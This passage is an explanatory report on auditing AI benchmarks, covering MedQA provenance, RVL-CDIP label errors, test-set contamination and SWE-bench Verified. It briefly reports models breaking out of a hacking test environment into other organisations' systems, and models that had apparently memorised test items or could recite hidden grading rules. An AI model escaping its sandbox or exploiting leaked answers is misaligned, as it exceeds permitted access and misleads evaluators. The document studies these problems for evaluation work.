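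The last step was a random split by question. Jin and colleagues don't explain how they identified duplicates, so two differently worded questions about the same case could be split between the training and test sets. This would matter most for a model trained on MedQA's training questions.

If a supplier claims that its model "passed the US medical licensing exam" and the evidence is a MedQA score, the hospital can tell from this trace that the model answered practice questions from three websites, with one wrong option removed from each question. This trace gives no reason to think that they are bad practice questions for medical students.

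### The RVL-CDIP audit

Tracing MedQA through public documents takes about a day. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report what a team can find when it also examines every item. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, and a model has to assign each page to one of 16 categories, such as letter, invoice or memo. Its makers took the pages in 2015 from an archive of about seven million documents that American tobacco companies had released because of lawsuits. RVL-CDIP became the standard test of document classification. Of 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification only on RVL-CDIP. The highest reported accuracy is 98.8%.

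The makers never published definitions of the 16 categories. Nobody knows for certain who assigned the original labels, though it was probably staff at the library that hosted the archive. Larson and Leach therefore had to write their own definitions before they could count errors. They based these on 1,000 pages from each category and settled unclear cases by following the most common existing labelling. For example, scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget".

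Seven student volunteers then checked all 400,000 labels over about two years. The project lead reviewed every label that the volunteers rejected or were unsure of, and a sample of those they accepted. By this count, 10.5% of the labels are faulty. About half of the pages with faulty labels fit none of the categories, over a third belong in a different one, and the rest fit several. The rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which are really memos. Larson and Leach acknowledge that another team might distinguish letters from memos differently, so the figure measures disagreement with their definitions. Even so, a model can't reach 98.8% on this test without reproducing most of the faulty labels.

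A common method for finding label errors flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. It caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of these errors, because they were so consistent that the model had learned them as rules.

To find duplicates across the splits, Larson and Leach used one program to pick the ten training pages most similar to each test page, and two others to compare each pair's visual details and text. On 1,472 pairs that people had already judged, the method made no false matches and found 82.9% of the true ones. It found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training split for 35.2% of the test pages. The definition is broad, since it counts two different orders on the same printed form. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can recognise an order form, because the model mostly has to learn the layout. The validation split had almost the same rate, 35.4%, which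 suggests that the duplicates were spread throughout the collection, so shuffling the pages into new splits wouldn't remove them.

The collection process also left marks on the pages. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped documents with identification codes, which appear on about 92% of the pages. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type. Among handwritten pages, for example, 99.9% of the codes begin with a 5. Larson and Leach trained a simple classifier on the codes alone, and it chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

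The leading models don't seem to have owed most of their accuracy to the codes. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of one well-known model, Donut, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, but most of the others they tested lost less than five points. Models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP mostly did slightly better without the codes, so erasing them hadn't made the pages harder to recognise. The trained models seem to have used the codes mainly on pages with faulty labels, where the page's content didn't help predict the label.

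Larson and Leach then retrained 13 models and tested them with all three faults repaired. The scores rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points, because correcting the labels raised them more than the other repairs lowered them. Larson and Leach also collected 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources, in 12 of the same categories. Seven models that classify pages by their appearance, trained on the original labels, scored 22 to 28 points lower on these documents than on the benchmark. Three models that mainly use the text scored only 2 to 6 points lower. A company that chose a model by its RVL-CDIP score could easily have picked one that did badly on its own documents.

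Larson and Leach trace all these problems to the archive's origin: lawyers assembled it for lawsuits, and nobody prepared it for machine learning. This explains the stamped codes and the narrow range of documents very well, but the duplicates less well. Product specifications were the worst category, with a match for 82.2% of test pages, and file folders were the best, at 2.0%. Standard forms would produce this pattern in any company's files, with or without a lawsuit. Larson and Leach treat the idea that provenance predicts faults as a hypothesis well supported by one case, which seems right. An evaluator can use it to decide where to look first.

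### What provenance can prove

Good provenance can establish where the items came from, whether anyone has altered them, and in what order things happened, but not that the source suits the new use. In RVL-CDIP, the stamped codes are provenance records that tie most pages to a particular place in a public archive. Few benchmarks have better evidence of origin, but that evidence doesn't show that a 1970s tobacco memo is a good test for software that will sort today's invoices. The codes also gave models a way to guess the labels.

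Sometimes a file also comes with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash when a modern method is used. If a benchmark's makers publish a hash, a user can confirm within seconds that their copy is identical to the original. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The makers sign the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the user got the public key from a trustworthy source, they can detect a forged file even when someone has replaced both the file and the hash on a website.

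Hashes and signatures don't show whether a file's contents are correct. If Jin and colleagues had signed a file containing a wrong answer, the signature would prove that they approved the file with that answer in it. A signed date would prove that the file existed by then, but not that the questions were new, and MedQA's questions were on public websites before any MedQA file existed. A different hash doesn't prove tampering either, because converting a file to another format or reordering its lines changes the hash without changing any question. A user whose hash doesn't match should therefore compare the questions themselves.

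The copy of MedQA's download instructions on Ecosyste.ms links to a Google Drive file but gives no hash. The hospital can calculate a hash for the file it uses and keep it with the results. If it tests a new model next year, it can compare hashes to check whether it is using the same questions.

### When nobody recorded the provenance

Most benchmarks have gaps in their provenance. Börjesson and colleagues conclude that even thorough descriptions of data will always be incomplete, and suggest filling the gaps by working with the people who created the data and by extracting information from the data itself.

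Larson and Leach did much of the second. The original RVL-CDIP files are named after the stamped codes, so the names alone link pages to the archive. The names also predict the category with 68.8% accuracy, almost as well as the codes do. Larson and Leach also reconstructed the category definitions, but theirs describe what each category contains, not what the makers intended. They suspect that neighbouring codes appear on similar documents because companies kept similar documents in the same files, but no record of the numbering exists to confirm this.

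The hospital could run a similar check on MedQA by drawing 30 American questions at random, searching the web for a distinctive sentence from each, and noting the site, the author and the answer now given there. If all 30 were on the exam-preparation sites, it could be about 95% confident that no more than a tenth of the questions came from anywhere else. It would need to check each match, because many pages now reproduce MedQA and a page with the same question may have copied it from the benchmark. The websites may also have revised their answers since 2020.

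The hospital should record whatever it finds this way as an inference, with the evidence, and keep it separate from what Jin and colleagues reported. If a search finds nothing, the entry should be "unknown". A gap is worth filling only if the answer could change a decision. The age of a treatment question could matter, because it affects whether the reference answer is still right. It probably doesn't matter which of the three websites a question came from, since all three were for medical students.

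## Checking whether models have trained on the test items

Even if the hospital traced every MedQA question back to its author, it wouldn't know whether its three candidate models had been trained on those questions. That depends on each model's training data, which MedQA's documentation can't describe. At most, a benchmark card can state when the items became public, which helps a reader guess how likely a leak is. The hospital therefore has to check each model separately, and again when a supplier releases a new version.

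### Five routes to the answer

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination, according to what reached the model and when. People usually picture contamination as a copy of the test in the training data.

| Type | What reached the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself, even if reworded or translated | A MedQA question with its answer | Keeping the items out of training data |
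| Derivative | The material behind the item | The case report on which an examiner based a question | Checking the sources of the items |
| Temporal | How something turned out after the item was written | The result of a drug trial that the item asks the model to predict | Asking about things nobody knows yet |
| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | Thousands of practice questions in the same style | Changing details that shouldn't affect the answer |
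| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A web page that the model looks up | Cutting off access and reading the logs |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. A model can still have read the case reports behind a question that nobody has published.

Whether having read the case report gives a model an unfair advantage depends on what the test should measure. It doesn't if the test measures medical knowledge, but it does if the test measures diagnostic reasoning and the model can recall the conclusion instead of working it out. Alaa and colleagues describe MedQA in both ways, so the hospital has to decide how it wants to interpret the score before it can tell whether this is a problem.

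Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. This rule works less well for MedQA, because its questions were on exam-preparation websites before Jin and colleagues turned them into a benchmark. A model that learned the questions from those websites has seen the test items themselves, but Jin and colleagues could not have prevented this.

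Distributional contamination can happen without anyone breaking a rule. MedQA's training split contains thousands of questions in the same style as the test questions, and developers are free to use it. A model trained on it may have learned to answer exam questions in a way that won't help it respond to a patient's message. Evaluators can look for this by changing names, numbers and irrelevant details in the test questions. Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to choose the changes before scoring and report scores for both the original and changed questions.

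The hospital can mostly prevent acquired contamination by turning off web search while it runs MedQA. Prevention is harder with capable agents. In July 2026, models whose safeguards had been deliberately relaxed for a test of hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them an answer key.

### The arithmetic of a leak

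Suppose a model gets a share *p* of unseen questions right and a share *q* of questions it has seen, and that it has seen a share *c* of the test. Its score is then

score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq* = *p* + *c*(*q* − *p*)

*With invented numbers,* a model that gets 45% of unseen questions and 90% of seen ones right, and has seen 20% of the test, scores

0.45 + 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.54

or 54%, which is nine points above its accuracy on new questions. The hospital would see only the 54%, and a model that had seen nothing and really did get 54% right would look identical.

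To work backwards, the hospital would need to know *c* and *q*:

*p* = (score − *cq*) / (1 − *c*)

The hospital will rarely know either. But *q* can't exceed 1, so the hospital can calculate a worst case for any value of *c*. If a candidate scores 92% and has seen half of MedQA, it would get at least (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 84% of unseen questions right. A hospital that only wants to exclude models below 80% could safely keep it. If the candidate had seen four fifths of the test, the worst case would be 60%, so the score wouldn't show that the candidate meets the 80% threshold.

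Training on test items distorts rankings more easily. Suppose model A has seen none of the questions and scores 88%. Model B has seen half of them. It gets 96% of those right and 84% of the rest, so it scores 90%. The hospital would pick B, although A is better on new questions.

The formula assumes that seen and unseen questions are equally hard. They may not be, because widely copied questions may also be widely explained online.

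### A test set labelled "train"

Test items can leak into training data without anyone trying to cheat. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give an unusually frank account of how they made this mistake with Soofi S, their open model for the two languages. The leaked test was GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

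One of their training datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks. The software that assembled it selected splits by their labels. GPQA's questions are all meant for testing, but they come as a single split that the Hugging Face website labels "train" by default, so the software included all of them. The training data therefore contained reworded GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German, including questions from GPQA-Diamond, the subset that the team used to evaluate the model.

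The team was tracking the model's benchmark scores at this stage and noticed nothing wrong. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions came in. The 11.1-point gain didn't stand out because scores over the same period rose 18.3 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 9.0 points on a set of science and maths questions. Shortly after the release, outsiders found the GPQA questions by looking through the published dataset.

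Droste and colleagues think the leak inflated the score slowly, so that the increase looked just like real improvement. That is plausible, but the same figures would also fit a leak that added very little. To find out, someone would have to repeat the training without the leaked questions.

The team removed its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for every model in its comparison. It found the same fault in three other benchmarks, but had not used them to evaluate Soofi S. Its software now accepts only splits on a list checked against each benchmark's original publication. The team will also search its training data for word sequences that overlap with its test questions. The list would have prevented this leak, but the search might well have missed it because the questions had been reworded and translated.

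A single word of metadata was enough to contaminate the model. Comparing that word with GPQA's own publication would have revealed the problem in advance. The model's scores didn't show the leak. People found it because they could read the training data, which a hospital buying a commercial model usually can't do.

### What open training data allow

Developers often build training datasets from other datasets, so test items that leak into one can spread to many. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) maps these connections for datasets used in post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Starting with 83 popular datasets, software agents read each dataset's web page, papers, code repositories and blog posts to identify the other datasets its makers had used, then repeated the process for those. The resulting lineage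 graph has 430 datasets and 971 links.

Researchers found 19 datasets that contained items from at least one of five benchmarks. Two training datasets had directly included one of these benchmarks, a set of competition-level mathematics problems called Omni-MATH, and contained 79.48% and 57.97% of its problems. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, did not use Omni-MATH as a source but inherited 37.95% of its problems from those two datasets. Anyone who read only Caco's own list of sources would have missed the overlap.

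*OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier project from the same laboratory, built a similar graph of 411 datasets and found a training dataset that includes a version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The project also ranks training datasets by how well models trained on them do on 22 benchmarks, including Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench. A dataset that contains the test items could therefore rank higher because of the leak, and other developers would then be more likely to build on it.

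A lineage graph shows where to look for test items without a search of millions of examples. It can also connect a dataset to its source even after someone has reworded every question. But the agents rely on what dataset makers have written down, so they can't recover a source that the makers forgot or concealed, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The alternative is to search the training data itself. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA did this for the post-training data of its latest open models. Software first reduced each training example to its problem statement and removed standard phrases. It then compared the example with every question in 30 benchmarks, looking for shared word sequences and similar meaning. A language model classified each likely match, separating real leaks, such as paraphrases or revealed answers, from questions that only had a similar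 style. Finally, the software removed the examples classified as severely contaminated.

The 20,671 training examples removed for matching benchmark questions made up about 0.09% of the data. They matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks, or 6.0% of all the questions. A small share of the training data can thus affect a much larger share of a test.

NVIDIA also tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of harmless questions on the same subjects. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one harmless question. If real leaks were as hard to spot as these, the judge would have missed roughly 3,000 to 5,500 examples in addition to those removed. Real leaks may well be easier to spot, since many are exact copies, so this estimate is rough.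 The search also didn't cover pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text.

Leaked test items tend to be concentrated in a few sources. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another family of open models, lists what the developers removed from each dataset. One multilingual collection lost 60,367 of its 346,751 examples, or 17.41%, because they matched benchmark items. Most of the other datasets listed lost less than 2%, and several lost nothing, so an average over all the training data would not have shown this concentration.

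### Tests that need only the model

When the training data are secret, an evaluator can still look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the test items. One statistical test uses the order of the questions. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it assigns a higher probability to text it has memorised. Jin and colleagues divided MedQA at random, so the order of the questions in the test file should be arbitrary. A model that was not trained on the file should therefore not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other.

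The evaluator calculates the probability that the model assigns to the file in its published order and to each of 99 shuffled copies. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. If the published order does get the highest probability, that is fairly strong evidence that the model has trained on the file. Oren and colleagues published a test based on question order in 2024, and *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) notes that such tests have an exact guarantee about false positives.

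The test does not guarantee that leaks will be found. It could miss a leak if a model learned MedQA's questions one by one from exam-preparation websites, because the model would never have seen them in the benchmark file's order. The test also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, which suppliers of commercial models may not provide.

Jin and colleagues also shuffled the answer options, so the hospital could try a simpler test: show a model the questions without the options and ask it to supply them. A well-informed model might guess some of the wrong answers an examiner would choose, but it would have only a 1 in 24 chance of putting four options in the same order as the file. A model that repeatedly matched the order would almost certainly have seen MedQA or a copy. Failure would prove little, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite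 the options.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used recitation to test four public base models, which have only been pretrained. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. The study counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in its prompt.

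Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, in one case including the original's spelling mistake. It also recited 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. DeepSeek's model recited 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. Most of the ERNIE results are hard to explain unless the model trained on the test items. All four models also seemed to recite between 12% and 15% of the items in WinoGrande, but they need not have trained on them. WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce the second by slightly changing the first.

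The study then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

These corrected scores probably exaggerate how much the leak helped, because they assume that ERNIE would have failed every item it could recite. On GSM8K its score fell from 91.21% to 17.21%. All of those 17.21 points come from the 19.9% of items that it didn't recite, so it must have got about 86% of those right. If it had never seen them, its accuracy on new questions would be about 86%, and the leak would have added only about five points. But a model that can recite four fifths of a test has probably seen the rest too, so the leak may have added more. The true effect is therefore between a few points and 74, and checking what the model can recite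 isn't enough to narrow that range.

The same study looked at agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks their work with tests that they can't see. In one task, an agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and the hidden test checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. The instructions don't include the ranges, but when researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges.

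A model could know the usual vocal ranges from any harmony textbook, so this example is fairly weak evidence. The comparison with the previous version is stronger. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 in 1. When asked to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned such requirements in 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 in 6. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only one attempt per task and another model judged whether a statement matched a hidden rule. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose earlier report this part of the study repeated, had also changed a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which is difficult to explain as good guessing.

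Evidence from altered tasks is more ambiguous. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have learned the original tasks too well, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Testing a model known not to have trained on the originals would help to separate these explanations.

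Other methods compare a model's confidence on items it may have seen with its confidence on similar items it hasn't seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that most such detectors do little better than guessing on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as most leading models now do. The hospital should therefore take a positive result seriously, but it shouldn't treat a negative one as proof that the model hasn't trained on the test items.

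### Measuring what exposure does

None of these methods shows how much a leak changed a score. Singh measured this directly by controlling what each model saw. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values to choose from. Only one value made the program work, and the correct choice depended on an arbitrary fact that the task didn't mention. A model that hadn't learned the fact could only guess and would be right about 25% of the time.

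Half of the tasks were database queries and half were in Python. For each model and each kind of task, Singh trained two add-ons, one on the facts for half of those tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, and then tested both on all of them. Each task therefore had an exposed and an unexposed result, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't explain the effect. With two models and two kinds of task, there were four comparisons:

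| Model | Tasks | Not exposed | Exposed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

All four differences were statistically significant. More worrying for evaluators, rewording the tasks left the effects almost unchanged, at between 3.21 and 10.31 points. Changing the structure of the database or program weakened some of the effects, but they were still between 2.80 and 5.60 points. A model may therefore have seen the original questions even if its score doesn't drop when an evaluator rewords them.

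Subtracting Singh's figures from a MedQA score would be a mistake, because they are estimates of *q* − *p* in the formula above for tasks where only memory can help. On a medical question, a model can combine a half-remembered answer with what it knows about the disease. Each fact also appeared 64 times in the add-on's training data (32 times in each of two formats), and the effects presumably depend on the settings Singh used to control how strongly the add-ons influenced the models. The effects in the table also vary by model and task, since Gemma gained more than Mistral on database queries and less on Python.

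To get a figure for MedQA, the hospital could test its three candidate models on new questions of the same kind. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which some popular models lost up to 13% of their accuracy when researchers replaced GSM8K with new problems designed to match it. If the hospital's doctors wrote 100 new exam questions, the margin of error for a model that gets about 90% right would be around six points either way, so they could detect only a fairly large effect from leaked questions. The new questions might also be harder or easier than MedQA's, but that would affect all three models, so the hospital should look for one whose score drops much further than the others. If two scores fall by three points and the third by fifteen, the third model has probably trained on a good deal of MedQA.

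### Private test sets

One way to prevent leaks is to keep the test private. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which lets developers volunteer their models for testing on data that they have never seen. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Organisations can also contribute their own data and tasks and receive a detailed assessment of how leading models perform on them, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026).

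That second option is close to what the hospital needs, because it would let someone with a specific purpose supply the test and keep the items away from developers. However, the programme doesn't yet have a task like answering patients' messages.

A private test would largely prevent direct contamination, but outsiders couldn't inspect the items. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that private benchmarks in general make independent verification harder. Larson and Leach, for example, could not have counted RVL-CDIP's faulty labels without seeing every page. The hospital couldn't even read ten questions to see whether they resembled its patients' messages. It would have to trust whoever runs the test to have checked the answers and to be right about what the test measures.

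The organiser could avoid some of this loss by publishing a sample of typical items, or by letting independent experts examine the full set under a confidentiality agreement. It could also replace the questions regularly and publish the old ones. People could then inspect the old questions, but Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's.

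Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more radical solution, which is to publish some of the numbers a language model calculates when it reads a question, instead of the question itself. A model could use these numbers to answer the question but couldn't easily learn from them. The numbers would have to be translated accurately from one model to another, which may prove difficult. Evaluators still couldn't read most of the questions, although the proposal includes a sample in plain text.

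Keeping a test private doesn't keep it useful forever either. In Akhtar and colleagues' small sample, private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. A private test can also leak through use. If the hospital tests commercial models on its collection of patients' messages, it will probably have to send them to the suppliers' servers. Besides protecting the patients, the hospital should get a written commitment that the suppliers won't keep the messages or train on them. Otherwise, it may not be able to use the same test next year.

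### What developers report

For most commercial models, only the developer can search the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), which examined the practices of 30 developers, argues that developers should disclose how much of the test data also appears in their training data for every benchmark on which they publish results. This is a reasonable minimum, because readers can fairly ask a developer that advertises a score whether training on the test items could have raised it. But this rule wouldn't help a hospital that runs MedQA itself on a model whose developer has never reported a MedQA score.

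In a more recent count, of documents instead of developers, Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers examine the first capability score in each of 38 model developers' reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Only 5% of the documents fully described the controls against direct contamination for that score, and 21% at least mentioned the subject. None covered all five types. The readers often disagreed about how to classify a document before a third person settled the differences, and a report may discuss contamination for a later score. Even so, the hospital is unlikely to find the answer in a published report.

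Even when a developer reports a search for test items, some may remain in the training data. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, scanned all their training data for 208 benchmarks and logged every line they removed. They removed 197,149 matches, but only for the 18 benchmarks on which they reported results, so items from the other 190 could remain in the data. They also say that their method, which looks for shared sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words), won't find reworded or translated items. A supplier that removed matches this selectively could truthfully tell the hospital that it had "decontaminated" its training data, even if all of MedQA was still in it.

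A developer can also use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model without training on it. If a team keeps whichever version scores best, the final score will be somewhat too high, even if the answers were never in the training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) found a version of LiveCodeBench among the validation data for one of NVIDIA's models, although developers also report LiveCodeBench scores as evaluation results. The same audit found that records of such uses were scattered across model cards, dataset cards and figure captions, where few buyers would look.

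The hospital should therefore ask each supplier whether it searched for MedQA by name, in both pretraining and post-training data, and whether the search could find reworded questions. It should ask how many matches the supplier found and whether it removed them. It also needs to know whether the supplier trained on MedQA's training split or used MedQA scores to choose between versions of the model.

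Some suppliers won't answer, and the hospital can't verify the answers it does get. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an entry, with a reason: nobody could find out, nobody checked, or somebody knows but won't say. The hospital should treat these reasons differently. If a supplier hasn't searched its training data for MedQA, the hospital can ask it to do so before signing a contract. If a supplier has searched but refuses to give the result, the hospital would be sensible to give that model's MedQA score very little weight.

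## Inspecting the test items and the scoring

Jin and colleagues don't describe doctors checking MedQA's reference answers, so the hospital still doesn't know how many of those answers are right. Tracing the questions to the websites they came from and searching for them in training data can't settle this. Someone has to examine the questions and the program that marks the answers.

### Answering without the key

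The hospital has a computer pick 100 of the 1,273 test questions at random. Two doctors then answer them separately without seeing the reference answers, because people who know the official answer can usually think of a reason for it. The doctors may also write "none of these" or "more than one".

If both doctors agree with the key, the question is probably sound. If either disagrees, a third doctor joins them to look up the evidence and decide whether the doctor or the key was wrong. At least one of the three should know American practice, or they might record a difference between American and British practice as a mistake in the key. A British hospital should count these differences separately from mistakes, though both matter to it.

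The doctors then sort the faults by type, since each type has a different remedy.

| Fault | In a medical exam question | In a programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | The key names a drug that doctors should no longer use | The tests require the program to do the wrong thing |
| Ambiguous item | Two options are defensible | The description has two reasonable readings, and the tests accept one |
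| Unsolvable item | The question refers to an X-ray that is missing | The tests check a feature that the description never mentions |
| Scoring too strict | The scorer expects "C" and rejects "(C)" | The tests reject a working solution because it uses a different name |
| Scoring too lenient | The scorer accepts an answer that lists every letter | The tests accept a solution that does half the job |

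To find the last two faults, the hospital runs the scorer on answers whose correct mark it already knows. For MedQA, it could enter the right letter in several forms, then a wrong letter, a blank and all the letters at once. If a benchmark has written answers, the check also needs correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, since DROP's strict measure rejected many of those.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a more thorough version for a benchmark of 100 programming tasks. Before release, each task's scorer had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that did nothing. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions that the scorer must classify correctly. The alternative solutions test whether the scoring is too strict, and the lazy and deceptive ones test whether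 it is too lenient. The other tasks have only the basic checks, which a fairly crude scorer could pass.

### How many items to check

Suppose the doctors check 60 random questions and find no faults. If a share *p* of all the questions were faulty, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

so the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the questions are faulty. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the sample size.) This still allows for about 62 faulty questions in the test. It also assumes that the doctors notice every fault. If they notice only 80% of them, the upper limit rises to about 6%.

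If they instead find 15 faults in 100 questions, the best estimate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 23%. That is enough to show that MedQA has a problem, but not to measure its size precisely. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many questions. For example, 60 faults in 400 would give an interval from about 12% to 19%.

Whether a fault rate is tolerable depends on how well the models do. A model that scores 92% on MedQA misses 102 questions. Suppose 5% of the reference answers, about 64, are wrong. If the model answered all of those questions correctly, it would be marked wrong on each, and most of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the reference answers. For a model that scores 40%, the same 64 questions would hardly matter.

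Checking only the questions that models get wrong is an efficient way to find faults, because many of them are there, but it gives a poor estimate of how common faults are. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are faulty, and a model fails 80 of those and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Anyone who checks only the 170 failures will find that 47% are faulty, although the true rate is 10%, and will miss the 20 faulty questions that the model passed. Questions that are scored too leniently will mostly be among those missed, since lenient scoring turns failures into passes.

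The hospital can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the 830 questions the model passed. If it checks 83 of them and finds two faults, it can estimate that the 830 contain about 20, which brings the total to about 100.

Benchmark makers have the same problem when they keep only the tasks that are hard for current models, because broken tasks also look hard. Pigott selected the final 100 tasks partly this way, so the checks on the scorers are more necessary.

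### SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, shows how much careful reviewers can miss. The benchmark contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a problem report submitted to the project and the code as it was before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The model isn't given the tests that decide whether it succeeded. Some of these tests should fail before the repair and pass afterwards, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. The project's developers wrote the tests for their own repair and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

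*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove the unfair tasks. They recruited 93 software developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three to a task, working separately. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed every task that any reviewer rated 2 or 3.

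This removed 68.3% of the tasks. In one removed task, the tests required a warning message with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. The final 500 tasks came from the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2%, partly because a larger share of the final tasks were easy, though scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

The release was unusually well documented. OpenAI published the instructions to reviewers and every rating, and warned that models had probably seen the tasks in training because the projects were public. But it mainly asked reviewers about unfair failures, leaving them only a general comment field to report tests that were too easy to pass.

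OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

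OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't give. For example, one task is to write a program that reads type hints, but the tests fail unless the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. One of these tasks came from a repair that fixed three problems, but its description covers only one of them. OpenAI called the first kind of test "narrow" and the second "wide", and both reject correct solutions.

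OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 tasks that the engineers judged faulty make up 16.4% of the full 500. If those judgments are correct, the overall fault rate is at least 16.4%, because the engineers didn't check the other 362 tasks. Most tasks with overly lenient tests would be among those 362.

Three reviewers had approved each of the 82 tasks in 2024. Even after three reviews, many faulty tasks can remain if most of the original tasks were faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the original tasks were faulty and each reviewer had a 60% chance of noticing a given fault. All three would miss it 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. Out of 1,000 tasks, about 45 faulty ones would remain alongside 300 sound ones, so 13% of the cleaned benchmark would still be faulty. The engineers in 2026 may also have applied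 a stricter standard.

The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which software version had introduced it. As with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, this suggests that the model had seen the answer.

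OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, to test whether they had memorized the tasks. All three reproduced a repair or the exact wording of a description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked some in its prompts, so a second model checked for this in the strongest cases. But OpenAI published selected examples without a count for each model, so they don't show how much memorization raised the scores.

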